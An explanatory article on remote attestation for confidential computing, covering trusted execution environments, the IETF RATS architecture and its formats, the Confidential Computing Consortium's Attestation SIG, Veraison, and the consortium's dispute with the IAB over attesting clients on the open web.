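# Remote attestation in confidential computing: the Confidential Computing Consortium, Veraison and the IETF RATS standards

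## Why confidential computing came to require attestation, 2019–2022

Remote attestation lets one machine give another signed evidence of its hardware and software state. A hospital that rents a server can use it to check which program is running there before sending that program patient records. Remote attestation is part of confidential computing, a group of processor technologies that shield data from the rest of the machine while a program works on it. Chip makers use different report formats, and three connected efforts are meant to make the checking open and interoperable: the Attestation Special Interest Group (SIG) of the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body; the RATS (Remote ATtestation procedureS) standards of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards; and Veraison, open-source software for checking attestation evidence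 that began at the chip designer Arm.

### The customer's problem

Encryption commonly protects data stored on a disk or crossing a network. Data in use is harder to protect because an ordinary program has to decrypt data before computing on it, and on a rented machine the provider's software runs underneath the customer's. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, starts from the premise that a cloud provider can read the memory of its customers' virtual machines without restriction.

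Processor makers responded with the trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose code and data the processor protects from the rest of the machine, including its operator's software. The processor decrypts data as it arrives from memory, using a key specific to that workload, and encrypts the results before sending them back. Intel's SGX protects part of a single application, while AMD's SEV-SNP, Intel's TDX and Arm's CCA protect a whole virtual machine, which lets the customer run existing software unchanged. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) lists three properties that a TEE must provide with "a level of assurance": unauthorised parties cannot view the data in use, alter it, or alter the running code. The paper does not specify how much assurance is enough.

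A remote customer cannot see any of this. The customer supplies a program, but the provider's machine, which the customer has no reason to trust, copies it into memory and starts it. That machine could run the program outside any TEE and read everything. It could also run an altered copy inside a genuine TEE, and that copy could send the data out itself even with memory encryption working correctly. Hiding a password in the program so that the customer can recognise the real one does not help because, as ANSSI points out, the program is unencrypted before launch, and anyone who can read it can read the password.

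### From a hash to the maker's certificate

Attestation closes this gap with a few standard cryptographic techniques. One is the hash, a short, fixed-length fingerprint of a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly create a second file with the same hash. When the host loads a program into a TEE, the hardware hashes the initial contents of the TEE's memory and keeps the result, called the measurement. The customer has the original program and can therefore calculate the expected measurement in advance.

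The measurement then has to reach the customer unaltered, and a digital signature lets the customer confirm that it has. The signer computes the signature from the message with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that this key signed exactly this message. In a TEE, the private key stays in the hardware, where the operator's software cannot read it.

A signature alone does not prove that a report is recent, so a dishonest host might record a good report and replay it later from a different program. To prevent this, the checking party sends a nonce, a value it uses only once, and the hardware signs it with the rest of the report.

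In the vocabulary of the RATS standards, the machine that reports on itself is the attester, the party that checks the report is the verifier, and the party that acts on the verdict is the relying party. An exchange close to the consortium's own example, with ANSSI's detail on certificates filled in, goes like this:

1. The verifier opens a secure connection to the attester and sends it a nonce.
2. The attester passes the nonce to its trusted hardware and asks for a report.
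3. The hardware gathers the measurement, the processor model, the firmware version and the security settings, and signs them together with the nonce.
4. The attester sends the signed report back.
5. The verifier checks the signature. It then follows a chain of certificates, which are signed statements about who owns a key, from the key in this processor up to a root key that the chip maker has published.
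6. The verifier checks that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the measurement and settings with reference values, the known values it is willing to accept.

Choosing those reference values is partly a matter of policy. Fernandez (2023), in *Why is Attestation Required for Confidential Computing?*, gives firmware as an example. The chip maker knows which versions have security holes and the cloud provider installs the patches, but the customer is responsible for the data and has to make sure the installed version meets the customer's own policy.

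The verdict matters when access to data depends on it. Fernandez describes a key server that releases the key to a machine's encrypted disk only when the evidence meets the policy. A machine with outdated firmware still starts up but never gets the data. The report can also carry a key for an encrypted connection, so the customer knows the connection ends inside the TEE that produced the report.

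Many machines have a simpler device that can attest, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). This security chip holds keys, accumulates measurements and signs reports of them, called quotes. As the machine starts, each component hashes the next one before running it, and the TPM updates a register with each hash *m* by the rule $r_{new} = H(r_{old} \,\|\, m)$, where *H* is the hash function and $\|$ joins two values end to end. Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a value of its choosing, so the final value depends on every component and on their order. A TPM can therefore report what started on a machine, but it does not protect a program while it runs. According to the consortium's comparison of TPMs with confidential computing, a typical TPM protects only keys, cannot run a customer's code, and cannot guarantee that the data given to it is correct.

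### What the signature proves

A report that passes every check shows that a genuine processor loaded code with the expected hash, and that the processor is a known model with known firmware and its protections switched on. This assurance depends on the manufacturer, and Fernandez says that a customer who trusts the company that made the hardware can trust the report. It also depends on the signing keys staying secret, and ANSSI notes that hardware attacks have exposed such keys in the past.

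The hash identifies the code but doesn't show whether it is safe. If a customer's application has weak passwords or a flaw that lets an attacker inject database commands, a correct measurement only confirms that the flawed version is running. ANSSI cites both as problems that confidential computing does not address. The same is true of a program deliberately written to cause harm.

According to the consortium, attestation shows that the attester was in a trusted state when it generated the evidence. ANSSI explains that the state can differ later because, in virtual-machine TEEs and in SGX since its second version, the host can add pages of memory after startup, and the hardware neither measures them nor includes them in the report. The usual remedy is a trusted boot chain, in which the hardware measures a small, carefully reviewed program, that program checks the next one before running it,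 and so on. In October 2025 ANSSI judged this chain impossible to complete on the confidential virtual machines then for sale in the cloud. The provider supplies the first firmware and often does not let customers review it, and the checks usually stop at the operating system's kernel, before they reach the application the customer cares about.

The gap remained in 2026, when MITRE, which runs research centres for the US government, put out a draft *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* for comment until 31 August. According to the draft, most attestation models verify trust only at boot, although an attacker can compromise a workload at any time afterwards. It proposes checks that continue while the program runs. The framework's two founding partners, Fr0ntierX and Invary, have their own runtime-monitoring technology and so stand to benefit from this diagnosis, but ANSSI, which sells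 nothing, describes much the same weakness.

These limits also apply to artificial intelligence, where a report can identify a model only if someone has measured it. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tested such measurement for AI agents, programs in which a model takes actions on someone's behalf. An agent's signed log shows what its own software reported, so an operator who had secretly swapped the model could still produce a well-formed log. Sokolov therefore put a digest representing the model into a TPM register and had the TPM sign a quote covering the registers, a nonce and the hash of the agent's recorded outcome. When Sokolov changed the model digest, the registers no longer matched the reference values. A replayed quote failed the nonce check, and a forged outcome did not match the valid quote. The experiment shows that the binding works, but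 not yet on real hardware, because the TPM was a software emulator. The digest also did not come from a real model file. A Google DeepMind pilot used real hardware for a different purpose. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe outside testers putting secret questions to a Gemini model inside Google's Confidential Space, with cryptographic verification that neither side could see the other's material.

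### The consortium and its definition

On 21 August 2019 the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared open-source projects, announced plans for the Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry body behind much of this vocabulary. The Linux Foundation's *New Cross-Industry Effort to Advance Computational Trust and Security* (2019) named ten companies: Alibaba, Arm, Baidu, Google Cloud, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Red Hat, Swisscom and Tencent. The consortium was formally founded on 17 October. The Linux Foundation's *Confidential Computing Consortium Establishes Formation with Founding Members and Open Governance Structure* (2019) lists Alibaba, Arm, Google Cloud, Huawei, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat as premier members, along with nine general members, including ByteDance, Fortanix and VMware.

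The Confidential Computing Consortium is funded by members' dues. A governing board controls the budget, and a Technical Advisory Council oversees the technical work. Under the consortium's membership terms, premier members pay $60,000 a year and get a vote on both bodies. General members pay between $5,000 and $30,000 depending on headcount, and approved nonprofits, open-source projects and government bodies pay nothing. Membership is still growing. The consortium's *Welcome to the October 2026 Newsletter* (2026) lists Alpha Compute as a new premier member. Among the founders, at least, the votes went largely to companies that design the chips and run the clouds that attestation is supposed to check, and attestation also needs those companies' cooperation.

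Both 2019 announcements describe processing encrypted data in memory without exposing it to the rest of the system, and neither uses the word "attestation". The first three projects (Intel's SGX development kit, Microsoft's Open Enclave SDK and Red Hat's Enarx) were tools for writing or running programs inside TEEs. The consortium's early definition had the same emphasis, describing confidential computing as the protection of data in use by computing in a hardware-based TEE.

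On 2 November 2022 the consortium issued version 1.3 of its technical paper, which defines confidential computing as protecting data in use "by performing computation in a hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". The word "attested" was the only change to the definition.

The consortium did not explain the change to the wider community at the time, as Fernandez, who works at Microsoft, acknowledged on the consortium's blog the following April. Fernandez gives two reasons for the change. First, many members had always regarded attestation as an implicit part of the design, and something so central belonged in the formal definition. Second, vendors' security assurances had often fallen short, and after years of data breaches customers wanted to see the evidence for themselves. The second reason seems weightier. Without attestation, a remote customer cannot tell whether a machine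 has a genuine TEE and must take the provider's word for it, which the technology was meant to make unnecessary.

Under the new wording, computing inside a TEE that lacks attestation no longer counts as confidential computing. The TEE itself still qualifies as a TEE, because the same paper lists attestability among the features that a TEE "may" have. Arm's older TrustZone is an example, and ANSSI leaves it out of its analysis because it does not offer remote measurement and attestation of the code it runs. The definition sets no minimum for what an attestation report has to cover or who has to check it, so a cloud service whose first firmware no customer can inspect may still count as "attested".

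### The Attestation SIG

When the definition changed, the consortium's Attestation SIG had already existed for at least a year and a half. The SIG is a subcommittee of the Technical Advisory Council. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Committees* page lists three subjects for it: how confidential environments can work with each other and with ordinary ones, how attestation can strengthen existing ways of authenticating and authorising users and machines, and what new procedures attestation makes possible. Anyone may attend its meetings, held every second Tuesday, and it publishes the agendas, minutes and recordings.

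The Confidential Computing Consortium's list of SIG meetings from April 2021 to April 2024 gives a fair idea of the work. The first entries are an introduction to Veraison and talks on draft standards for tokens, reference values and attestation results. Later entries cover Intel's TDX, an attestation interface in the Linux kernel, policy enforcement in Microsoft's confidential containers, an attested TLS project and the formal analysis of such protocols. The SIG spent much of the spring of 2022 on ways to combine attestation with TLS, the protocol that secures most internet connections, or a similar protocol. It held eight talks on the subject over four meetings, followed by a wrap-up session.

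That series led to the clearest example of how the group operates, which Cen and Middleton describe in *Unifying Remote Attestation Protocol Implementations*. Several open-source projects had implemented RA-TLS, a scheme from an Intel white paper. A server inside an enclave (SGX's term for a TEE) generates a key pair, puts a hash of the public key into its attestation report, and places the signed report in an extra field of the certificate it presents to clients. The client checks the report before trusting the key. But the white paper did not specify the extra field's identifier, the allowed report types or how to hash the key. Each project had filled these gaps differently, so a client from one could not talk to a server from another.

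The SIG invited the projects to present their designs and recommended further study. Cen and Middleton's group then catalogued the differences, drafted a common design and brought it back to the SIG. They aligned it with a draft industry standard for attestation certificates, registered the data labels it needed with the internet's central registry, and set up a public repository for interoperability tests. The SIG cannot require projects to adopt the design, so the group's last step was to file issues and proposed code with each one. Gramine and RATS-TLS had finished their versions when Cen and Middleton wrote. For Open Enclave and Intel's SGX development kit, they reported only that the requests had been submitted.

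## A common architecture and a dispute over its use, 2023–2024

The incompatible versions of RA-TLS were one case of a wider problem. TPMs, Android phones and the login devices of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops replacements for passwords, each had their own way of attesting, so a relying party that dealt with several makers had no common way to process their devices' attestations. The IETF formed the RATS working group for this reason, according to the group's charter in *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*.

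Organisers presented an early version of the charter, the IETF's *Draft Charter* (2018), at a meeting on 6 November 2018. The proposal was still out for public review on 18 February 2019, according to the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS* (2019), and the IETF formed the RATS group soon afterwards. The IETF initially excluded procedures for comparing a machine's claims with reference values from the group's scope. A second charter, approved on 3 June 2022 according to the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS* (2022), added formats for endorsements and reference values. Formats for the rules that decide which machines to accept are still outside the charter.

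The IETF group published its architecture in January 2023 as RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023). It defines a vocabulary and a set of relationships. Its status is "Informational", and it contains no protocol or message format, so two products can both follow it and still be unable to exchange messages. Birkholz and colleagues also accept that nobody can tell how well a system handles the threats they list until there is a specific protocol to examine.

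### Seven roles and one decryption key

One of the RFC's use cases shows how the roles fit together. A manufacturer sells devices that run its machine-learning model, and it wants to keep the model secret from attackers, who may include the customer. The device already holds the encrypted model, and the manufacturer's server releases the decryption key only if the device passes attestation. The RFC specifies only the attester and the relying party in this case, so the list below shows one plausible way to assign the other five roles.

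| Role | In the example | Consumes | Produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attester | The customer's device | – | Evidence |
| Verifier | An attestation service | Evidence, endorsements, reference values, appraisal policy for evidence | Attestation results |
| Relying party | The manufacturer's key server | Attestation results, appraisal policy for attestation results | – |
| Endorser | The chip maker | – | Endorsements |
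| Reference value provider | The firmware developer | – | Reference values |
| Verifier owner | The attestation service's administrator | – | Appraisal policy for evidence |
| Relying party owner | The key server's administrator | – | Appraisal policy for attestation results |

Four of these parties do their work before the device requests anything. The chip maker issues an endorsement, which is a certificate for the chip's signing key. The firmware developer supplies reference values, often hashes that must match exactly, though a policy can also accept a range of values or any value on a list. The attestation service's administrator writes the rules for judging evidence, and the key server's administrator writes separate rules for using the result.

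The key server needs its own rules because a device can be healthy without being authorised. The chip maker's endorsement may cover every chip of that type, including those in devices whose owners never paid for the model. Birkholz and colleagues make the same point about office networks, where a company may want to admit only the laptops it owns, not every healthy laptop of the same make.

One organisation can hold several roles. If the device manufacturer also ran the attestation service, it would be both verifier and relying party. A firm that is both endorser and reference value provider can include the reference values in the endorsement.

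### The passport and the background check

The RFC describes two routes for the evidence and the result. In the passport model, the device collects a verdict and carries it to the key server, much as a traveller gets a passport from one authority and shows it to another:

1. The device sends its evidence to the attestation service.
2. The service checks the evidence against the endorsement, the reference values and its policy, then signs an attestation result and returns it.
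3. The device stores the result without interpreting it and presents it to the key server.
4. The key server checks the service's signature, applies its own policy and releases the key.

The device can show the same result to other relying parties. It gets no key if it cannot reach the service to obtain a result, if the service rejects the evidence, or if the key server's policy rejects the result.

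The background-check model resembles an employer checking an applicant's references. The device gives its evidence directly to the key server, which forwards it unread to the attestation service. The service appraises the evidence as before but sends the result to the key server, which then applies its own policy.

In both models the key server has to parse only the attestation result, because the verifier can translate the makers' many evidence formats into one vendor-neutral result. This is why Birkholz and colleagues consider a standard format more important for results than for evidence in the passport model. In the background-check model, the key server's protocol with the device also has to carry the evidence, though the server does not need to parse it.

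The key server has to trust the verifier, and through it the chip maker, in both models. The models differ more for the device, whose evidence can reveal outdated firmware or personal information. In the background-check model, the device gives this evidence to the relying party as well as the verifier. The passport model can keep it from the relying party, but the stored result is older each time the device reuses it. A relying party can also combine the models by running a background check and giving the device the result to use as a passport elsewhere.

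### What measures what

Within the attester, the RFC distinguishes the target environment, which is being examined, from the attesting environment, which collects claims about the target and usually signs them. The two need to be isolated from each other, or the target could forge its own report. A TPM only accumulates the measurements that other components send it, so in a system that uses one, the attesting environment is the TPM together with those components.

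On a typical machine, the same component has both roles in turn. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a device with start-up code in read-only memory (ROM), a bootloader and an operating system kernel. Each component measures the next before starting it. The final evidence contains claims about the bootloader, signed by the ROM code, and claims about the kernel, signed by the bootloader. A compromised bootloader could make false claims about the kernel, so the verifier must check the claims about the bootloader before relying on anything the bootloader reports. The bootloader must also be unable to change the claims about itself.

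Nothing measures the ROM. The verifier accepts it because an endorser vouches for it, which makes the ROM a root of trust. In the model-key example, the manufacturer would also want the kernel to measure the application that decrypts the model, adding another layer and a third set of claims. Without that layer, the key server could confirm that an approved kernel was running but could not identify the program that would receive the key.

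A composite device has several attesters side by side. The RFC's example is a large network router whose slots each produce evidence, although only the main slot can contact the verifier. That slot, the lead attester, gathers the others' evidence and adds its own claims about how the router is put together. It can also act as a verifier inside the router, appraising the other slots and passing on the results. This reduces the outside verifier's work, but the outside verifier then relies on the main slot to appraise the other slots correctly as well as to report truthfully.

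### Three ways to show that evidence is fresh

A nonce is only one way to establish how old evidence is. If the attester and verifier have synchronised clocks, the attester can sign the time along with its claims, and the verifier can subtract that time from the current time to get the evidence's age. The verifier's age limit has to allow for the largest permitted difference between the two clocks. This method needs no challenge, but the attester needs a clock that the verifier can trust. Many TEEs have no clock of their own and would have to use that of the host machine, which they are supposed to be protected from.

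Nonces avoid the clock problem. They cost an extra round trip, and the verifier has to remember every nonce it has sent. In the passport model the relying party may need to send its own nonce too. A nonce also shows less than it might seem to, because it dates the signature and not the measurement. If the attester can reliably report how long it held a measurement before signing, the verifier can apply a stricter test:

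$$(t_{appraised} - t_{nonce}) + (t_{signed} - t_{measured}) < \text{limit}$$

The verifier's clock gives the first difference and the attester's clock gives the second, so the clocks do not have to agree. Suppose a device measured its kernel three hours before signing, and the verifier appraised the evidence two seconds after sending the nonce. The nonce alone gives an age of two seconds, but the full sum is three hours and two seconds.

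The remaining method uses epoch IDs, which a central distributor sends to all participants at intervals. The attester includes the latest ID in its evidence, and the verifier checks that it is recent. One ID serves any number of machines, so the verifier doesn't have to track a nonce for each one. Only the distributor needs a clock. But because messages arrive at different times, the verifier usually has to accept a few earlier IDs to avoid rejecting good evidence.

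The distributor and the network also become targets. Someone who can alter the IDs can hold every participant in one epoch indefinitely. Authenticating the messages prevents this, and sequence checks can reveal missing or reordered IDs, but Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that those checks do not stop an attacker from delaying the IDs. A verifier could then accept evidence from before a machine was compromised. In March 2026, the IETF was still working on this approach in a draft on "epoch markers", which an "Epoch Bell" sends out.

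### Who has to trust whom

Trust in this architecture begins with trust anchors, which are normally public keys held in protected storage, with limits on what their owners may vouch for. In the example, the key server stores the attestation service's key, and the attestation service stores the chip maker's.

The key server never examines the evidence, so an attacker who took over the attestation service could approve any device and collect the model key. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a cautious relying party could first require attestation from the verifier. This helps, but in the RFC's version the relying party must appraise the verifier's evidence itself. It then needs some of the expertise it was using a verifier to avoid, though only for one kind of machine.

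An honest verifier can still reach a wrong verdict if someone tampers with its policy, endorsements or reference values. This risk was being debated in April 2026. Under one proposal, an "aggregator" would gather endorsements and reference values from several suppliers for verifiers to look up. The IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), a draft by researchers critical of the group's recent work, contends that a malicious aggregator would break the security of the whole system.

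Physical access is a harder problem. A manufacturer's endorsement normally covers identical chips wherever they are, but someone holding a device can attack it in ways a remote attacker cannot. An organisation may therefore trust the machines in its own locked building but not the same model elsewhere. It can store each machine's key directly as a trust anchor or, if it has many machines, run its own endorser that vouches only for those. Neither option helps the manufacturer in the example much, because its devices are in customers' homes and offices, and customers are among the people it wants to keep out. It has to rely on the chip's resistance to physical attack.

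### What the architecture leaves out

Sardar of TU Dresden and Fossati and Frost of Arm criticize the RFC on three points in *SoK*, a poster surveying attestation in confidential computing. They object that local attestation is out of scope, so the architecture cannot express Intel's mechanisms. They also say that it cannot express anonymous attestation, such as Intel's EPID, in which a processor signs as an unidentified member of a group, and that it is ambiguous in places, for instance about roles and entities. Fossati and Frost had given input on the RFC, according to its acknowledgements, and both have since co-written RATS drafts.

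Local attestation is how one enclave proves its identity to another on the same machine. Intel's SGX uses it as a step towards remote attestation. The application's enclave proves itself to a special quoting enclave, which signs the report that leaves the machine. The RFC allows roles to communicate within a device, and its "inside verifier" looks much like the quoting enclave, so "cannot express" seems too strong. But the RFC puts the means of communication inside the device out of scope, so it does not cover the step on which Intel's design depends.

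The complaint about anonymity is stronger. Birkholz and colleagues mention Direct Anonymous Attestation only briefly and refer readers to a separate draft. In such a scheme, an issuer gives each device a credential, and the device later proves that it holds one without revealing which. The working group's draft, in its ninth revision in March 2026, introduces a "DAA Issuer" and maps it onto the existing RATS roles. The need for this addition supports the critics, but if the mapping works, the original seven roles do not have to be replaced. Sardar and colleagues' alternative keeps all seven, adds an identity supplier and explicitly shows the attestation request and challenge.

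The RFC defines a role as something an entity performs, then often uses "device" loosely to mean "entity". Such slips can be confusing. For example, the RFC's list of timed events has a relying party passing an attestation result to a relying party, while the diagrams show the attester passing it on. Sardar and colleagues submitted errata, and the IETF's record of the RFC links to errata. Errata can correct a wrong word in a published RFC, but they cannot be used to add anonymous attestation.

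### The argument over the open internet

The next objection was to using attestation at all in some settings. In 2023 a proposal for browsers, Web Environment Integrity, would have let websites check that a visitor's device and software were authentic. The Internet Architecture Board (IAB), the committee that oversees the internet's overall design, responded on 25 September. It accepted that attestation is valuable for services that deliberately restrict access, citing RFC 9334 as an example, but called the approach "not appropriate" for openly accessible services (IAB, 2023).

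The IAB distinguished between checking a user and checking a user's software. Anyone can write a new email program, and users can log in to it with the same password they used before. If the server requires proof that a particular program is running, the new one will fail even if it follows every email standard. The IAB feared that this would lock users into a few applications and obstruct new protocols, audits and security research. It preferred signals that establish something narrower, such as that a human is involved, with a clear fallback for clients that cannot attest.

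The Confidential Computing Consortium (2023) wrote to the IAB asking it to amend the statement. The consortium's Technical Advisory Council approved the letter on 2 November, and Dan Middleton of Intel sent it five days later. The consortium did not defend the browser proposal. It objected that the statement's title used "attestation" without qualification, and that a literal reading would discourage useful work such as detecting unpatched software or protecting workloads from malware. It also argued for separating mechanism from policy, because attestation only supplies information and any harm comes from a particular decision about how to use it.

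The complaint about terminology is the weakest part of the letter. The consortium says that it and the RATS group both use "attestation" in a specific technical sense, involving measurements "securely stored in hardware". The RFC is broader. It does not restrict the type of hardware or software that attests, and its examples include a simple Bluetooth speaker whose only isolation may be its sturdy case. The browser proposal was also similar in kind, since a website that accepts a third party's signed verdict on a visitor's device is a relying party in the passport model.

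Much of what the consortium wanted to protect was also outside the scope of the IAB's recommendations, which are about attesting clients. When a customer checks a rented server before sending it medical records, it is the server that is attested. But the consortium had a reasonable case for narrower wording, because the title does not make that limit clear and a program in a TEE can itself be the client of an open service.

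The RFC does separate mechanism from policy, with one policy for the verifier and another for the relying party. But the relying party's owner writes the second policy, and on the web that owner is the site, not its visitor. The RATS charter leaves out policy formats, so the standards don't limit what a site may demand. Once most devices can attest, each site can easily decide to turn away the rest. Eric Rescorla, whom the IETF's *WG Action* lists among the area directors when the RATS group was formed, shared the concern. Writing as Ekr on an IETF mailing list, Rescorla wrote that attesting client software is the main way to force particular behaviour on clients in an open system, and that it harms open source.

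The IAB never explains how to tell an open service from a restricted one, which is a weakness in its position. Free webmail, for example, is open to anyone but requires an account. The RFC's list of use cases includes FIDO login, in which any website may ask for proof that the device checking a user's fingerprint is trustworthy. This proof helps protect accounts, but it also lets the site refuse devices from some manufacturers.

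Both organisations favoured better privacy, and the consortium cited Direct Anonymous Attestation as work it valued. Mihalcea and Fossati's *Increasing Trust and Preserving Privacy*, presented at a conference in February 2024, likewise described building privacy protections into attestation to reduce its risks. These protections don't answer the IAB's main objection, because an anonymous attestation can hide a device's identity and still show that it runs unapproved software, so a site can still turn the device away.

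IAB minutes (2024) show that three members worked on a response with Hannes Tschofenig, a co-author of several RATS drafts. The board sent its *Reply to the Confidential Computing Consortium's Liaison Statement* (2024) on 9 February 2024. The IAB did not amend its statement as the consortium had asked, and the original version was still active in March 2026.

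## Veraison, from Arm project to working verifier, 2021–2026

Veraison provides open-source software for building a verifier, the most demanding role in the RATS architecture. Arm had started the project by the Attestation SIG's first listed meetings in 2021.

Arm is probably interested in Veraison because it licenses processor designs to other companies, which make the chips. A finished device may also have firmware from another company and an operating system from a third. Intel can publish one root key for the chips it sells, but no single company can do this for every Arm device. Anyone who verifies Arm devices therefore needs software that accepts keys and reference values from many suppliers.

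On 31 May 2022 the Confidential Computing Consortium welcomed Veraison as a project that builds "software components that can be used to build an Attestation Verification Service". Veraison therefore supplies the parts of a service that someone else has to run. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (Sokolov, 2026) describes a standard installation, which has separate services for loading reference values, running sessions with attesters and managing policies. A separate plug-in, called a scheme, handles each kind of evidence.

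Veraison's components let a hospital run its own verifier or pay a firm it trusts to run one. Whoever runs it has to collect the reference values and keep the schemes up to date. The alternative was one central service, whose operator could approve any machine for any of its users and would see evidence from all their machines.

### When the cloud provider checks itself

Who runs the verifier matters because, in the public cloud, it is often the provider, the company the customer is trying not to trust. In *SoK: A cloudy view on trust relationships of CVMs*, Eisoldt and colleagues (2025) examined the confidential virtual machines of the leading cloud providers. They assumed that the provider is untrusted, an attacker may control all the software underneath the virtual machine, and the hardware works as designed. They found that every major provider keeps control of critical parts of the software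 the customer has to trust, and some intervene in the attestation process. Most services still require customers to rely on the provider for attestation.

This is a serious problem for customers who must exclude the provider by law or regulation. Eisoldt and colleagues cite gematik, a German certification body for digital healthcare, which requires TEEs for electronic patient records. The infrastructure provider must be technically unable to access the cryptographic keys or build profiles of users. That rule is hard to reconcile with a provider that both runs the machine and decides whether it passes attestation.

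An independent verifier stops the provider from controlling the verdict, but it can't add anything to the evidence. On AMD's SEV-SNP, the launch measurement typically covers only the virtual machine's first firmware, not its operating system. Developers have patched the hypervisor and firmware so that the measurement includes hashes of the kernel and its start-up settings, but the customer benefits only if the provider uses such a setup. Many clouds also give each virtual machine a virtual TPM, software that imitates a TPM chip. Eisoldt and colleagues note that virtual TPMs usually keep their stored data in a file on the host. The file is often encrypted, but encryption alone does not stop someone from replacing it with an older copy. If the provider won't let customers review its firmware, as ANSSI found, even a customer's own verifier has no independently checked reference value for it.

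### What goes into the verifier

Evidence may arrive as an Entity Attestation Token (EAT), a format the IETF published as RFC 9711 in April 2025. An EAT is a set of named claims in JSON, a common text format, or CBOR, a compact binary one. Standard claims include the nonce, a unique device identifier, the manufacturer and the hardware version. A token can contain submodules, so a device made of several attesters can report on each one separately. Makers can add their own claims. Devices that follow Arm's Platform Security Architecture (PSA), for instance, list the hash and signer of each software component. TPM quotes and AMD's reports are not EATs, which is one reason Veraison needs separate schemes.

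The verifier also needs reference values to compare the evidence with. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) defines CoRIM, a CBOR format for reference values and endorsements. Each statement in a CoRIM links an environment, such as a chip model or one particular chip, to a measurement, a key or some other property. The supplier can sign the file or send it unsigned over a secure channel.

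The CoRIM draft also describes how a verifier should use these statements. The verifier keeps a record of each claim and of who made it:

1. It authenticates the evidence and enters the device's claims, with the device as their source.
2. It compares them with the reference values. Where one matches, it adds the manufacturer as a second source for that claim.
3. It looks for endorsements whose conditions the recorded claims meet. An endorsement might state that firmware with a certain hash has passed a certification test. The verifier then enters that new claim, with the manufacturer as its source.

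A policy can therefore require claims that the manufacturer supports, not just those the device makes about itself. CoRIM can also express a minimum, such as security version 5 or later.

CoRIM does not specify how the verifier finds the right file. Howard, Fossati and colleagues (2025) propose CoSERV, a format for queries and answers, in *Concise Selector for Endorsements and Reference Values*. The verifier names a device model, an individual device or a group, and asks for keys, endorsed values or reference values. It can also specify the device's state, which matters for a chip whose signing key changes with each firmware update. The supplier attaches the original query to its answer so that the verifier can detect when a cache between them returns the answer to a different query.

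CoSERV also supports aggregators, which critics of the IETF group's recent work regard as a danger to the whole system. Under "shallow trust", the verifier accepts the aggregator's combined answer, and the criticism applies in full. Under "deep trust", the verifier also receives the original suppliers' material and can audit the answer against it. This is a reasonable defence against an aggregator that alters values, provided the verifier does the audit, which the format makes optional.

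### What comes out

Fossati, Voit and colleagues (2026), in *EAT Attestation Results*, define EAR, the signed message in which a verifier returns its verdict. An EAR is itself an EAT. It gives each attester an overall status, normally accompanied by a "trustworthiness vector" of up to eight separate judgements. Voit, Birkholz and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions*, a companion draft known as AR4SI, define the eight subjects:

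- the identity of the individual device
- its configuration
- the programs and other files loaded into memory
- the file system
- the hardware and firmware
- whether outsiders can see the contents of memory
- whether stored secrets are encrypted
- the sources of the data it uses

Each judgement is a number. Values from 2 to 31 are "affirming", 32 to 95 are a "warning", and 96 to 127 are "contraindicated", meaning the verifier rates the attester untrustworthy in that respect. Zero means no judgement, and most of the negative numbers are for non-standard reasons. For memory visibility, 2 means a TEE encrypts the memory and hides it from the operating system, while 32 means other programs cannot reach it but the machine's operator may be able to. A hospital's key server could require a 2 for memory visibility without having to parse AMD's or Intel's report formats.

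The overall status can never be better than the worst judgement, but it doesn't show which judgements are missing. In an example from Fossati and colleagues, a verifier checks an Arm CCA machine and marks the customer's workload "affirming" on its identity alone. The verifier has no reference values for the workload's code, so it makes no judgement about the code, and the relying party has to complete the check. A relying party that read only the word "affirming" would not know to do so. It also would not learn how the verifier reached each number, because Voit and colleagues leave that explanation out of scope.

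The last format is the Conceptual Message Wrapper, which labels a message with its type so that one protocol can carry evidence, endorsements or results in many formats. An EAR can use it to enclose the original evidence for an auditor. The wrapper became a Proposed Standard in July 2026, according to the IETF's *RFC 9999 on Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Conceptual Message Wrapper (CMW)* (2026).

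| Format | Purpose | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EAT | Evidence and other sets of claims | RFC 9711 (April 2025) |
| Message wrapper | Labelling and grouping messages | RFC 9999 (July 2026) |
| CoRIM | Endorsements and reference values | Draft 12 (November 2026), in the working group's last call for comments |
| CoSERV | Fetching endorsements and reference values | Working group draft 07 (July 2026) |
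| EAR | The verifier's signed result | Working group draft 04 (May 2026), waiting for a document it refers to |
| AR4SI | The trustworthiness vector inside an EAR | Working group draft 10 (May 2026) |

The IETF group adopted EAR on 4 April 2025, according to the history of the IETF's *EAT Attestation Results*. The format depends on AR4SI, which is also unfinished. In the May 2026 draft of EAR, the security considerations section contains only the words "TODO Security".

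Some of the people who write these drafts also maintain Veraison's code. Sokolov names Thomas Fossati and Yogesh Deshpande as maintainers, and both co-wrote CoRIM. Fossati is also the first author of EAR and a co-author of CoSERV, and Deshpande is guiding Howard and colleagues' 2026 version of CoSERV through the IETF's process. Deshpande still works at Arm. Fossati, formerly at Arm, gave his affiliation as Linaro in May 2026 and NVIDIA in November. Employees of AMD, Alibaba Cloud and Fujitsu also co-wrote CoSERV, so the work around Veraison now extends well beyond Arm.

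This overlap lets the authors try out a format in working code before the IETF finalizes it. But their own code is weaker evidence than an outsider's that the format can be implemented from the text alone. The only implementations listed in the EAR draft are Veraison's own libraries, with the Go library rated alpha and the C and Rust libraries pre-alpha.

### A complete run

In June 2026, Sokolov ran evidence through Veraison from start to finish on a single computer. The experiment continued the earlier one on AI agents, which had used a simple home-made checker instead of a real verifier. The TPM was again a software emulator, so the experiment tested how Veraison handles evidence, not the security of a chip.

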